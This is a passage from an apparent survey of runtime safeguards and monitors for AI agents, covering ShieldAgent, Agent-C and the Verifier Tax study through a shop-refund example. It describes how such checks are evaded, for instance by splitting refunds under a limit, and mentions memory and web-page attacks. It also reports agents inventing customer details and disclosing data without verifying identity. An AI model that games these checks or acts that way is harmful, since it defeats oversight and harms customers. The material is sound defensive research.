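The word "verified" in VEPA's full title covers only these two checks. It doesn't mean that a change fixes the failure that prompted it or preserves every decision that was already right. VEPA balances those two goals by scoring each surviving set of rules on past failures and on past correct decisions, then choosing the set whose lower score is highest. If one set scores 0.9 on the failures and 0.6 on the correct decisions, and another scores 0.75 and 0.8, VEPA picks the second, although it leaves some failures unfixed and breaks some decisions that were right. In the researchers' test, VEPA's updates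 turned 3.8% of previously correct decisions into wrong ones, the lowest rate of the five methods compared. LiSA, which stores its lessons as ordinary text, had a rate of 8.5%.

A verified rule doesn't take effect until enough labelled actions support it. VEPA treats the rule's error rate `q` as unknown, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely at first. If `s` labelled actions agree with the rule and none contradict it, the probability that the error rate exceeds 5% is

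`P(q > 0.05) = 0.95^(s+1)`

VEPA activates a rule once the probability that it is wrong more than one time in 20 falls to one half or below. This takes 13 agreeing actions, which bring the probability to 0.95^14, or about 49%. Demanding 95% confidence would take 58 agreeing actions. Nguyen and colleagues chose the lower threshold so that the rules would grow quickly from few labels, and the setting is adjustable. They acknowledge that the evidence may be too favourable, because the same labelled actions can help to shape a rule and then count in its support.

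On recorded agent actions from three benchmarks combined, VEPA scored 0.86 and LiSA 0.80 on a measure that gives equal weight to allowing and refusing correctly, where 1 is perfect. With 10% of the labels deliberately flipped, VEPA led its nearest competitor by 0.81 to 0.77. These scores cover only the actions to which VEPA's active rules applied, which by the end was about 80–89% of new actions when each benchmark was run separately. VEPA also did best when a judge model handled the remaining actions. The verifier seems to matter, since removing it lowered the score by 0.13, more than removing any other component. But at a score of 0.86, roughly one decision in seven was wrong, which is far too many for a gate that controls payments.

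VEPA's rule language would also be a poor fit for the refund policy. Its conditions can test only whether a value is on a list, so the $1,000 limit would have to become a category such as "above the limit", which a model or tool would have to assign correctly. Each rule applies to one action at a time, so refunds split into amounts below the limit would pass. Missing information can also make a rule too permissive. For example, a rule that allows messages to anyone who is not an external recipient also allows messages whose recipient the parser couldn't determine, unless the rule explicitly excludes "unknown".

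### Checking a translation

The simplest remedy for an ambiguous sentence is to ask its author, as VeriGuard does when a user is available. But a model won't ask about a sentence it has confidently misread. To find out what to ask, two people or models can translate the sentence separately, and a solver can look for cases where their formulas disagree. If one uses `<` and the other `≤`, the solver finds a refund of exactly $1,000, and the manager only has to say whether the shop should pay it. The comparison misses mistakes that both translators make, such as leaving out the running total.

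There is little good evidence that another model can reliably judge the translation. Rosa and colleagues had a model compare each generated file with the English description, then checked 24 of its verdicts by hand. The model's verdict matched theirs in 13 cases. Of the 12 files it accepted, 9 were faithful to the description (75%), compared with 17 of all 24 (71%), so its approval added almost no information. The main experiments used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and a stronger model might do better. Wrong rejections can also make files worse when a program acts on them. In one set of planning problems, the share of files that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57% after GPT-4.1-mini revised them in response to automatic feedback, which included the judge's objections.

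Translating the formula back into English lets people check it without reading logic. The translator should be a fixed program if possible, because a language model that can see the original sentence may repeat it and hide any error in the formula. The AutoPlanBench benchmark supplies templates that turn each formal fact into a standard English phrase, so the same formula always produces the same text. Such text is stilted, and a reader can miss the difference between "less than $1,000" and "at most $1,000". A list of sample requests with their verdicts would make that difference more obvious if it included boundary cases, such as a request for exactly $1,000.

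A reviewer can also test a new rule on past calls, as AWS Greenlight's users can. This works well for finding rules that block legitimate work, but old logs may lack information the new rule needs. Hong and colleagues had this problem when counting violations. Some rules needed an extra argument in 6 of the 16 airline tools, such as the ID of the user cancelling a ticket, so they had to return the agent to the moment before its call and ask it to make the call again with that argument. With GPT-5, they couldn't reproduce the call in 10% of the airline tasks, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had broken a rule. A company that has only a log can't rerun the agent, and would have to collect the new field for a while before testing the rule.

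A person has to approve the rule, and that person needs to know the subject as well as the notation. A programmer could confirm that a dosage rule matches its English sentence and still not know that the unit is wrong. Reviewers may not understand what they approve, but the shop can at least save their decisions as tests. If the manager decides that an unapproved $1,000 refund should pass and a second $700 refund on the same order should not, the shop can run both cases against every later version of the rule.

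## Whether a safeguard's explanations are true and useful

Most people affected by the shop's refund rule will never read it. They will get a refusal and perhaps a reason. That reason may not be what caused the refusal, and even a correct reason may not help them.

### Four explanations for one refusal

Suppose the gate now permits a refund if the amount is at most $1,000 or if a supervisor has entered an approval in a database that the agent can't change. It refuses the $2,000 sofa refund. The shop could explain the refusal in four ways. An explanation is faithful by construction if the way the safeguard works guarantees that the explanation names what determined the verdict.

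| Form | Explanation of the refusal | Faithful by construction? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that fired | Rule 4: refunds above $1,000 need a supervisor's approval | Yes |
| Counterexample | The same request with an approval on record would pass | Yes |
| Chain of recorded facts | The sofa cost $2,000, the agent requested $2,000, and the database holds no approval for this order | Yes, if the gate computes its verdict from these records |
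| Judge model's paragraph | The customer mentions a manager's approval, but nothing confirms it and the amount is high | No |

A program that checks rules can name the rule behind a verdict because it reached the verdict by evaluating that rule. *AgentTrust* requires each verdict to include the rules that matched, the categories of risk detected, and any alert about a dangerous sequence of steps. This list can still mislead when a judge model is involved. If the rules result in a warning or a request for review, AgentTrust can consult a judge and keep the more severe of the two verdicts. If the rules would have allowed a call with a warning but the judge blocks it, the listed rules don't explain the block.

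The shop can find the counterexample by asking a solver for a request that the gate would allow for the same order, but it has to decide which details the solver may change. If the amount can change, the solver may return a request for a $1,000 refund without approval. That counterexample is also correct, but it shows the customer that she can avoid approval by asking for her money in parts.

The chain of recorded facts is most useful for a monitor with memory. Tether, for example, could explain a denied upload by identifying the step where the agent overwrote the report with the server inventory, which the rule's name wouldn't show. But the chain is only as accurate as the records, and it will omit an approval that nobody entered.

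A judge model's paragraph is part of its output and has no such guarantee. The judge might have refused because of the customer's spelling or the order of the rules in its prompt and still written the paragraph in the table.

Even a faithful explanation involves choices about what to include. The refusal depended on both the high amount and the missing approval, and changing either would have reversed it. An explanation that names only the missing approval is incomplete, but it gives the customer the reason they can do something about. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that anyone choosing a standard of faithfulness must justify it by the form of the explanation, the rules about what it must disclose, and the purpose of disclosing it. Its example is the notice a lender sends to someone it has refused credit, with the reasons selected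 by a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed. The shop has a smaller version of this problem, since an auditor will want both reasons.

### Early guardrail agents

Developers have tried to build safeguards that give reasons as reliable as a named rule without writing every rule by hand. *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) has a language model read the safety requirements and the agent's log, plan a check, and write a short program to carry it out. The program returns the verdict and the reason, such as a list of databases the user may not open. The reason is faithful to the program because the program computes both. But the model writes a new program for each check and may misread the requirements.

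Xiang and colleagues scored GuardAgent's reasons as well as its verdicts. They wrote 316 requests that physicians, nurses and administrators might make to a hospital agent. Of these, 162 needed data that the requester was not allowed to see. "Explanation accuracy" is the share of those 162 requests that the guardrail refused while naming every forbidden database and column. They compared GuardAgent with a judge model that received the same information but wrote no code.

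| Underlying model | Guardrail | Requests correctly refused (%) | Refused with a complete reason (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Judge | 88.9 | 41.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | GuardAgent | 96.9 | 96.9 |
| GPT-4 | Judge | 100 | 67.9 |
| GPT-4 | GuardAgent | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Judge | 96.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GuardAgent | 98.1 | 96.9 |

The GPT-4 judge refused every request it should have, but about 52 of its 162 reasons were incomplete. Many of the judges' failures involved columns that had the same name in two databases when the user could open only one of the databases. GuardAgent's code avoided this confusion by listing each database's columns separately. The gap was much smaller for Llama 3.3, the newest model in the test, so current judges would presumably do better. The measure also doesn't penalize a guardrail for naming too many items.

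The gap disappeared on a second test, with 200 web tasks and six rules, such as requiring a driver's licence to rent a car. The GPT-4 judge missed 35% of the violations, but it named the violated rules in every case it refused. Most of those refusals probably depended on a single rule, which is easier to report than a list of columns.

In *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the guardrail writes its own checks using two copies of the same language model. One copy retrieves the checks stored for similar actions and revises them, and the other drops any that are redundant or wrong and carries out the rest. Before an agent moves a file, for example, a check might use a tool to see whether the move would overwrite another file. The researchers measure whether the risk the guardrail detects matches the actual risk, so a correct refusal for the wrong reason doesn't get full credit.

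AGrail's explanations vary in quality because the model settles some checks with a tool and others by its own reasoning. A tool's result is a recorded fact that an auditor can look up, but the model's reasoning has the same weakness as a judge's written explanation. The stored checks also change as the system runs, so to reproduce a past refusal, an auditor would need a copy of the checks as they were then.

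### ShieldAgent step by step

ShieldAgent comes closer to a system of formal rules. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, describe roughly these steps:

1. GPT-4o splits policy documents, such as a company handbook, into separate policies. Each keeps its definitions, its scope and a reference to the source.
2. GPT-4o translates each policy into rules in temporal logic. The rules combine statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the refund exceeds $1,000".
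3. GPT-4o rewrites vague rules and merges duplicates. People can review the result.
4. The system groups the rules by the action they govern and learns a weight for each rule from labelled examples.
5. When an agent proposes an action, a language model plans how to find out whether each relevant statement is true. It can search the run or call tools, some of which are models themselves.
6. A program checks each rule against these values and lists the violated ones.
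7. A calculation using the weights produces the verdict.

ShieldAgent also writes an explanation in ordinary language.

The weights make the list of violated rules less informative than it looks. To reach a verdict, ShieldAgent compares two situations that are identical except that the agent takes the action in one and not in the other. The probability of each is

`P = exp(sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies) / Z`

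where `Z` makes the two probabilities add up to 1. ShieldAgent allows the action if

`P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε`

where `ε` is a threshold the user sets.

Suppose the shop's documents produce two rules. Rule A requires approval for refunds above $1,000 and has weight 2. Rule B requires a refund for goods that arrive broken and has weight 3. The sofa is broken and nobody has approved the refund. Paying satisfies only rule B, and refusing satisfies only rule A:

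`P(refund) = e³ / (e³ + e²) ≈ 0.73`

`P(no refund) = e² / (e³ + e²) ≈ 0.27`

The difference is about 0.46, so with `ε = 0` ShieldAgent would allow the refund and still list rule A as violated. If rule A had weight 4, the two probabilities would swap and ShieldAgent would refuse, but the list of violated rules would be the same. A faithful explanation would have to include the weights and the competing rule, and few customers would understand it.

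Chen and colleagues sensibly weight the rules, because some of those that GPT-4o extracts are inaccurate and treating all of them as absolute would block too many legitimate actions. The shop could avoid the problem by having a person correct the rules and then enforcing them strictly, but this is harder for a long handbook than for one refund policy.

ShieldAgent tests its safeguard on about 3,000 recorded runs by web agents. Some attacks planted false examples in the agent's memory, and others altered the web page. The table shows results for both kinds of attack.

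| Guardrail | Correct verdicts, memory / page attacks (%) | Violated rules named, memory / page attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy in one prompt | 73.3 / 75.8 | 31.5 / 31.5 |
| GPT-4o checking one rule at a time | 82.0 / 81.6 | 69.0 / 75.0 |
| GuardAgent | 81.4 / 84.8 | 55.9 / 70.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 90.4 / 91.7 | 87.5 / 92.7 |

With the whole policy in one prompt, GPT-4o gave the right verdict about three-quarters of the time but named less than a third of the violated rules, so its accuracy would have been a poor guide to the quality of its reasons. ShieldAgent did much better on both. As with GuardAgent, the measure of rules named does not penalize naming extra rules.

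Neither column measures the quality of the written explanation. Chen and colleagues come closest to measuring it, in a test that sends the guardrail's feedback to a working agent. On a software development site, ShieldAgent raised the share of successful tasks that also complied with the policy from 22.8% to 50.7%. They take this partly as evidence that the explanations are clear, but the agent might have improved just as much after a refusal with no explanation.

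### Models that reason from a written policy

The simplest approach is to give a reasoning model the written policy and let it decide. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes two models that anyone can download and use this way. The developer supplies the policy and the text to classify, and can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model.

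OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard models with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger model, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Because this measure is strict, accuracy on any single policy is presumably much higher. But OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. A company may therefore have to choose between a safeguard that shows its reasoning and a more accurate one that doesn't.

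OpenAI also warns that the chains of thought can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply. For example, the judge's chain of thought could include a 30-day return window that isn't in the shop's policy. OpenAI chose not to train the chains of thought directly so that developers could learn from them how the model reasons.

*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) aims to train guardrail models to reason more consistently, because some models identify a harm in their reasoning and then answer "safe", or find nothing wrong and answer "unsafe". To create training examples, the researchers give a teacher model the correct answer and have it write a justification. Other models score whether each justification applies the policy correctly and whether the answer follows from it, and the researchers keep only the examples that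 score well. They also train the model to preserve the connection between the parts of the network that produce the reasoning and the parts that produce the answer.

Both kinds of inconsistency became less common, but consistency and accuracy were fairly separate, since an explanation can be consistent with a wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues trained one version without the filtered justifications and another without the adjustment to the network. On harmful requests, the two had almost the same consistency score (9.13 and 9.11), but their F1 scores, which combine missed harms and false alarms, were 75.9 and 81.1. Models assigned the consistency scores, and Wang and colleagues say that more validation by people would help. They tested only on text, not on agents' actions.

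In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) removed most of the written reasoning. Their model does its analysis in ten internal steps that people can't read, then prints a short answer such as "unsafe, policy 3". It ran about 11 times faster than a comparable model that writes out its reasoning, and averaged 84.5% accuracy on the paper's main benchmarks. If written reasoning is an unreliable guide to the verdict, an auditor loses less than it seems, and still has the policy number, which is easier to check than a paragraph.

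Two 2026 papers, both titled *AdaGuard*, show how researchers currently evaluate safeguards that explain their decisions. The *AdaGuard* (2026) that applies user-defined policies measures whether the verdict and the cited rule are correct, but notes that the explanations were not checked for factual accuracy. The *AdaGuard* (2026) on judges that write out their reasoning scores that reasoning with a detailed rubric. A judge gets a low mark for naming only the general topic and full marks for identifying the exact detail that decides the case. It loses marks for applying a rule that isn't in the policy.

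This rubric would give the shop's judge a higher score for identifying the missing approval than for saying that large refunds are risky, and the first explanation is more useful to the reader. But the rubric measures only the quality of the written argument, so a judge that refused the refund because of the customer's name could still score well by citing the missing approval.

### Testing what determined the verdict

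To find out what determined a verdict, someone has to change the suspected cause and run the safeguard again. Li and colleagues did this with existing guardrail models before building their own. They took cases that broke a rule in the supplied policy and deleted only that rule. The correct verdict then became "safe", so a model that had been applying the rule should have changed its answer. In a separate test, they shuffled the rules, which should not change the verdict.

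| Model | Switched to "safe" when the broken rule was removed (%) | Accuracy, original order (%) | Accuracy, shuffled (%) | Verdicts consistent across orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 75.6 | 72.8 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 82 | 77.3 | 77.7 | 89.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36 | 81.7 | 74.2 | 86.7 |
| GuardReasoner-3B | Not tested | 60.7 | 67.1 | 65.7 |

DynaGuard is the only one of the three models in the removal test that its developers trained specifically to apply supplied policies. It had the highest accuracy with the rules in their original order, but it usually didn't change its verdict when the relevant rule was removed. Li and colleagues conclude that its training weakened its ability to follow the policy. It had probably learned what unsafe text usually looks like, which doesn't work well when a company's policy differs from the usual one. Such differences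 are the reason for supplying a policy.

The 64% for Qwen3-4B without reasoning may make the model look better than it is. Its F1 score was only 26.9% even with the full policy, so it may have answered "safe" most of the time. These are also small models, and a frontier model would probably score better. Still, none of the models here reached 90% consistency, whereas AWS has proved that the order of Cedar's rules never affects the verdict.

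The tests examine the models' verdicts, but they also provide evidence about the reasons the models gave. If the shop's judge refuses a refund and cites the approval rule, the shop can delete the rule and ask again. A second refusal suggests that the approval rule didn't determine the verdict, unless another rule also forbids the refund.

The shop could test the paragraph directly in a similar way, by sending the judge the same request under two customer names. If the verdicts differ and neither paragraph mentions the name, the paragraphs left out the reason for the difference. The shop could also add the approval that the paragraph says is missing. If the judge still refuses, the paragraph gave the wrong reason. Each test needs many repetitions because the judge's verdicts vary. In the ConsisGuard paper, Wang and colleagues summarize experiments on the written reasoning of language models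 more generally. These experiments showed that the reasoning can be a justification added after the fact, can be inconsistent, and can have little connection to the answer.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tests how agents behave when a safeguard's explanations are irrelevant or wrong. The safeguards it studies predict what a proposed action would do and feed the prediction back to the agent. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, replacing the predictions with irrelevant text raised safety adherence by 3.46 points but lowered task completion by 10.49 points. When the predictions were completely inverted, safety adherence reached 90.1, but agents completed only 13.7% of their tasks. Feedback from running the action in a sandbox gave a lower safety score, 84.7, but a completion rate of 78.3%.

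False feedback produced a better safety score than true feedback, probably because a confused agent does less. This casts doubt on the idea that ShieldAgent's explanations improved compliance, since almost any interruption might have helped. But the content of the feedback mattered a great deal for completing tasks, which fits Hong and colleagues' suggestion that naming the broken rule in a refusal helps the agent find a permitted alternative. In some runs, the agents also used the predictions to confirm actions they had already prepared.

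### What reviewers do with a prompt

A safeguard that refers decisions to a person helps only if that person reads the requests. Claude Code used to ask its users before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

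A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. To test whether people refuse dangerous ones, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. The testers knew it was a study but not which behaviour it measured. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The judge model behind Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

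Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model's rate didn't change with session length. The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the model missed, so using both would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The study supports a product decision by the company that ran it, and its conditions differ from ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose from a bad command, but they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The model's figure seems plausible because Sistla and colleagues found a similar one when they tested auto mode. The study's flaws seem unlikely to explain a gap of 75 points.

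The prompts in this study were faithful. They showed the exact command, which was clearly dangerous, but most testers approved it anyway. A better explanation can't help a reviewer who has stopped reading, so reducing the number of prompts probably matters more than improving their text.

The content of an approval prompt may also matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of this difference must come from people rejecting plans they don't like, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch. But it suggests that people pay attention when the question is about something they understand and care about. A supervisor at the shop who sees `refund(order=118, amount=2000)` with an "approve" button will probably click it. She is more likely to stop if the message reads "Did you approve a $2,000 refund for this customer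 by phone?", because she knows the answer.

Auto mode still falls back on people in difficult sessions. Claude Code returns to manual approval if the model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. A user who has just seen three refusals may be more alert than usual, but a session with twenty blocks is probably long, and Anthropic's testers did worst late in their sessions.

### Better judgement or more trust

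In Anthropic's study, no group of testers saw the same commands with an explanation, so we can't tell from it whether one would have helped. An experiment that adds explanations but measures only overall accuracy could give the wrong answer. Suppose a supervisor reviews 100 verdicts, of which 90 are right. Without explanations, she agrees with 80% of the right verdicts and overrules 40% of the wrong ones. With explanations, she finds every verdict more convincing and agrees with 95% of the right ones and 95% of the wrong ones. Her overall accuracy rises from 76% to 86%, but she now overrules only 5% of the wrong verdicts.

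| | Right verdicts she accepts (of 90) | Wrong verdicts she overrules (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 72 | 4 | 76 |
| With explanations | 85.5 | 0.5 | 86 |

Her accuracy has risen by ten points, but she now catches 5% of the wrong verdicts instead of 40%. She would make even more correct decisions, 90, by approving everything without reading it. If the shop employs her to catch the safeguard's mistakes, the explanations have made her worse at her job.

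This risk is greatest when a judge model writes the explanation, because its paragraph can sound equally reasonable whether the verdict is right or wrong. A named rule or a recorded fact gives the supervisor something specific to check against what she knows and dispute. The shop can measure the effect much as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing her a verdict it knows to be wrong, with the explanation the safeguard would normally give, and recording whether she overrules it.

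## Experiments with enforcement switched on

A supervisor can overrule a bad verdict and a gate can refuse a bad call, but the user's task may still be unfinished. Several research teams have therefore run agents with a control switched on and counted finished tasks as well as blocked calls. In some experiments, the agents completed more tasks within the rules than they did without the control. In the experiment with the worst result, they completed almost none.

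### Measuring a control by the finished work

These experiments mostly use five measures. The interception rate is the share of forbidden calls that the control stops. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted calls, or of harmless runs, that it stops. The completion rate is the share of tasks that end with the right result. The safe success rate is the share of tasks that end with the right result without the agent breaking a rule. Delay is the time or computation that the control adds.

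For `n` tasks, let `r` be 1 for a task the agent completed correctly and `v` be 1 for a task in which an action it carried out broke a rule. Otherwise each is 0. Then

`safe success rate = (sum of r × (1 − v) over all tasks) / n`

A blocked call doesn't make `v` equal to 1, because it never executes.

Suppose the shop owes ten customers refunds of more than $1,000 each. The agent should get a supervisor's approval before paying each one. The shop's gate checks for the approval but sometimes makes mistakes.

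| Task | What happens | Forbidden calls proposed | Blocked | Completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent gets approval and pays | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The agent gets approval, but the gate wrongly refuses the refund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–9 | Each agent tries twice without approval, then gives up | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | The gate blocks five unapproved refunds but misses a sixth | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
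| Total | | 20 | 19 | 2 | 1 |

The gate blocked 95% of the forbidden calls, but the safe success rate was 10%. The interception rate also rises when agents keep retrying blocked calls. If the agents in tasks 3–9 had each tried ten times, the gate would have blocked 75 of 76 forbidden calls, or nearly 99%, with no added benefit to the customers.

The safe success rate can mislead too. Without the gate, the agents would have paid all ten customers, eight of them without approval, for a safe success rate of 20%. The gate lowered that rate, although it cut unapproved refunds from eight to one. The rate counts both refused and unapproved refunds as zero, so a shop worried about fraud also needs to know the number of violations.

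The delay a safeguard adds depends mostly on what does the checking. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) reports that a prototype checking proposed changes to cloud infrastructure added a median of 12.4 milliseconds. A judge model needs at least one extra model call per check. The systematic review by Dantas and colleagues tabulated the delay of six runtime controls, but only AgentSpec had a published time per check.

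### AgentSpec's rules

AgentSpec is a small language for safety rules. He and Yu describe its rules as having a trigger, a condition and a response. In plain words, the shop's rule would be:

```
trigger:    the agent proposes a refund
condition:  the amount exceeds $1,000 and no approval is on record
response:   block the call
```

A developer can also choose to log the call or redirect the agent. According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, all hazardous actions by agents that control a body, such as a robot, and all rule violations in automated driving. Each rule took milliseconds to evaluate. These rates depend on how well the rule writers anticipated the dangers in those tests.

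In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a lower figure when they tested AgentSpec on customer-service tasks. With its rules in force, agents using open-weight models followed the policy 82% of the time on average. The researchers were comparing AgentSpec with their own system, Agent-C, and they point out that AgentSpec's rules can't refer to data held by the tools, such as the payment method recorded for an order.

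### Agent-C and the permitted alternative

The tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers under a written policy. The retail policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. When a customer in one task asked to return a camera, an agent guarded by DynaGuard, a model trained to apply supplied policies, looked up the order and disclosed its details without confirming the customer's identity.

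Agent-C's formal rule for this case covers the order of calls and the data behind them. Before the agent looks up an order, it must have found the customer by email, the order must exist, and that customer must own it. Agent-C enforces such rules while the model is still writing the tool call:

1. It reads the call written so far, even if the call is incomplete.
2. It fetches any data that the rules need from the tools.
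3. A solver checks whether the run would still comply if the call were added.
4. If not, Agent-C makes the model write that part again, with a penalty on the choice that broke the rule.
5. It repeats this until the call complies or the attempts run out.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C can replace a single argument in a call. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to request the whole call again. Either way, the agent can ask the customer for her email address, whereas an ordinary gate would only refuse the lookup.

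The table gives average conformance across the open-weight models and benchmarks tested, and the share of retail tasks that Qwen3-32B, one of those models, completed within the policy. That share is close to the safe success rate.

| Control | Average conformance (%) | Retail tasks completed within policy, Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 | 25.5 |
| DynaGuard | 73.8 | 9.6 |
| AgentSpec | 82.3 | 37.4 |
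| Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 |

DynaGuard nearly doubled average conformance, but with it Qwen3-32B completed well under half as many retail tasks within the policy as with no control. Both systems with formal rules did better than no control. Agent-C also helped stronger models, but by less, raising the share of tasks completed within the policy from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5 and from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

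Dantas and colleagues attribute these gains to the permitted alternative. They may be right, but the comparison with AgentSpec can't establish this, because Agent-C's rules can also express more than AgentSpec's. Hong and colleagues found that plain refusals from formal rules didn't reduce task completion either.

The 100% is what a working gate should achieve on its own rules, but those rules can be looser than the policy. τ-bench's policy says that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Agent-C's condition for gift-card refunds, which Kamath and colleagues call a faithful translation, requires only that the payment method's name contain "gift_card". As written, it would accept another customer's gift card unless the refund tool or another rule rejected it.

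### ProbGuard's early warnings

ProbGuard, first called Pro2Guard, is designed to intervene before the agent proposes a forbidden call. It uses recorded runs to estimate how often the agent moves from one kind of situation to another. These estimates form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next step depends only on the current situation. ProbGuard uses the model to calculate the probability that a run will reach an unsafe state, and can intervene if that probability is too high.

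Suppose the shop's past runs show that after a customer claims a manager's approval, the agent searches for a record of it 60% of the time, pays immediately 30% of the time, and refers the customer to a person 10% of the time. After a search, it still pays without approval 10% of the time. The probability of an unapproved refund is then

`after a search:  0.1`

`after the claim: 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36`

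With a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard would raise a warning as soon as the customer made her claim. If the agent searched first, the risk would drop below the threshold.

Dantas and colleagues report that ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% in household tasks, while agents completed 80.4% of the tasks. The completion rate doesn't measure how many tasks the agents completed safely. In automated driving, ProbGuard warned at most 15.84 seconds before a violation, without false alarms. The reviewers found no study that compared ProbGuard with outright blocking on the same tasks.

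ProbGuard's statistical guarantee links the accuracy of its warnings to the number of recorded runs, but it presumably holds only while the agent keeps behaving as it did in those runs. A new model or a determined attacker could change the probabilities, whereas a rule about unapproved refunds would still apply.

### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether blocking forbidden calls leads to safe completion. The study ran agents with three designs on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. In the first, the agent's calls executed immediately. In the second, the same language model acted as a planner, an actor that proposed calls and a verifier that approved or rejected them. The third added the policy's rules to the verifier's instructions.

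The verifier was therefore a judge model. When it rejected a call, the actor received the reason and tried again. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal went through anyway. This happened in only 28 runs, and counting them as failures would have removed only one success.

The researchers used two fairly small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, and ran every combination three times, for 2,970 runs in total. The verifier intercepted at most 94% of non-compliant calls, with GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. The table compares the first design with the third.

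| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier (%) | Completed safely, no verifier (%) | Completed, verifier with policy (%) | Completed safely, verifier with policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 0.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 0.7 | 25.3 | 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Across all three designs, safe success exceeded 5% in only one of twelve settings, where it was 5.3%. The agents often made up customer details they should have asked for, and after a refusal they seldom found a permitted way to finish.

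The "tax" in the title is the verifier's overhead. The designs with a verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls and used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Dantas and colleagues report that "Enforcement reduces SSR" (the safe success rate), but the table doesn't support this. The rate was almost zero without the verifier and stayed the same or rose slightly with it. The completion rate hardly changed either.

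### Whether the result generalizes

The main reason for doubt is that the models completed at most 29% of the tasks even with nothing blocking them. Kamath and colleagues report that GPT-5, which is no longer among the strongest models, completed 66.1% of its τ-bench tasks within the policy without any control. Their paper appeared a few months before the verifier-tax study, so it isn't a follow-up, and the two teams may have counted violations differently. But their result makes a general limit on enforcement unlikely. Sah and colleagues themselves say that much larger models may recover from refusals differently.

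The study's numbers are also hard to interpret. In the retail tasks, 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's runs contained an identifier that the agent had invented or could not trace to a source, although the verifier supposedly intercepted 94% of forbidden calls. This is probably because its instructions required it to approve every tool that searches for data, including the customer lookup, so it had to let an invented name through. The interception rate presumably excludes such calls.

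The labels may also be too strict. A script marked the violations, which included any identifier "not grounded in retrieved environment state". Read literally, this could include an order number that the customer typed. The researchers checked the script's labels with GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test, and mention no human check.

In a separate series of runs, the researchers varied the turn limit to see whether the agents had run out of time. Allowing more than 30 turns didn't help. But with a limit of 15 turns, GPT-OSS-20B completed only 3.2% of the retail tasks in this series, compared with about 21% in the main experiment under the same limit. The researchers say the two figures aren't comparable because the series used independent randomness in the simulated customer. The gap is far larger than the variation they report between the main runs, so something else probably differed.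 The claim that agents almost never recover from a refusal in the retail tasks also rests on little evidence. For GPT-OSS-20B, the researchers report no successes after three safety rejections.

Dantas and colleagues searched until 30 August 2026 and found no replication, but they did find two newer benchmarks with a related pattern. In one, which covers web, mobile and robot-like agents, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of its tasks while meeting every safety constraint, even though no control was blocking it. In the other, an agent designed for safety came much closer than ordinary agents to completing tasks safely. Both results suggest that the agent's own ability matters at least as much as the control.

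Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier the agent didn't get from an earlier tool result. A formal rule suits this check because tracing a value to its source requires no judgment. The program would also have to accept details typed by customers so that they could log in. Of the seven systems whose coverage Dantas and colleagues compared, only Agent-C checks whether credentials are genuine, and it does so only partially.

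### Replaying recorded attacks

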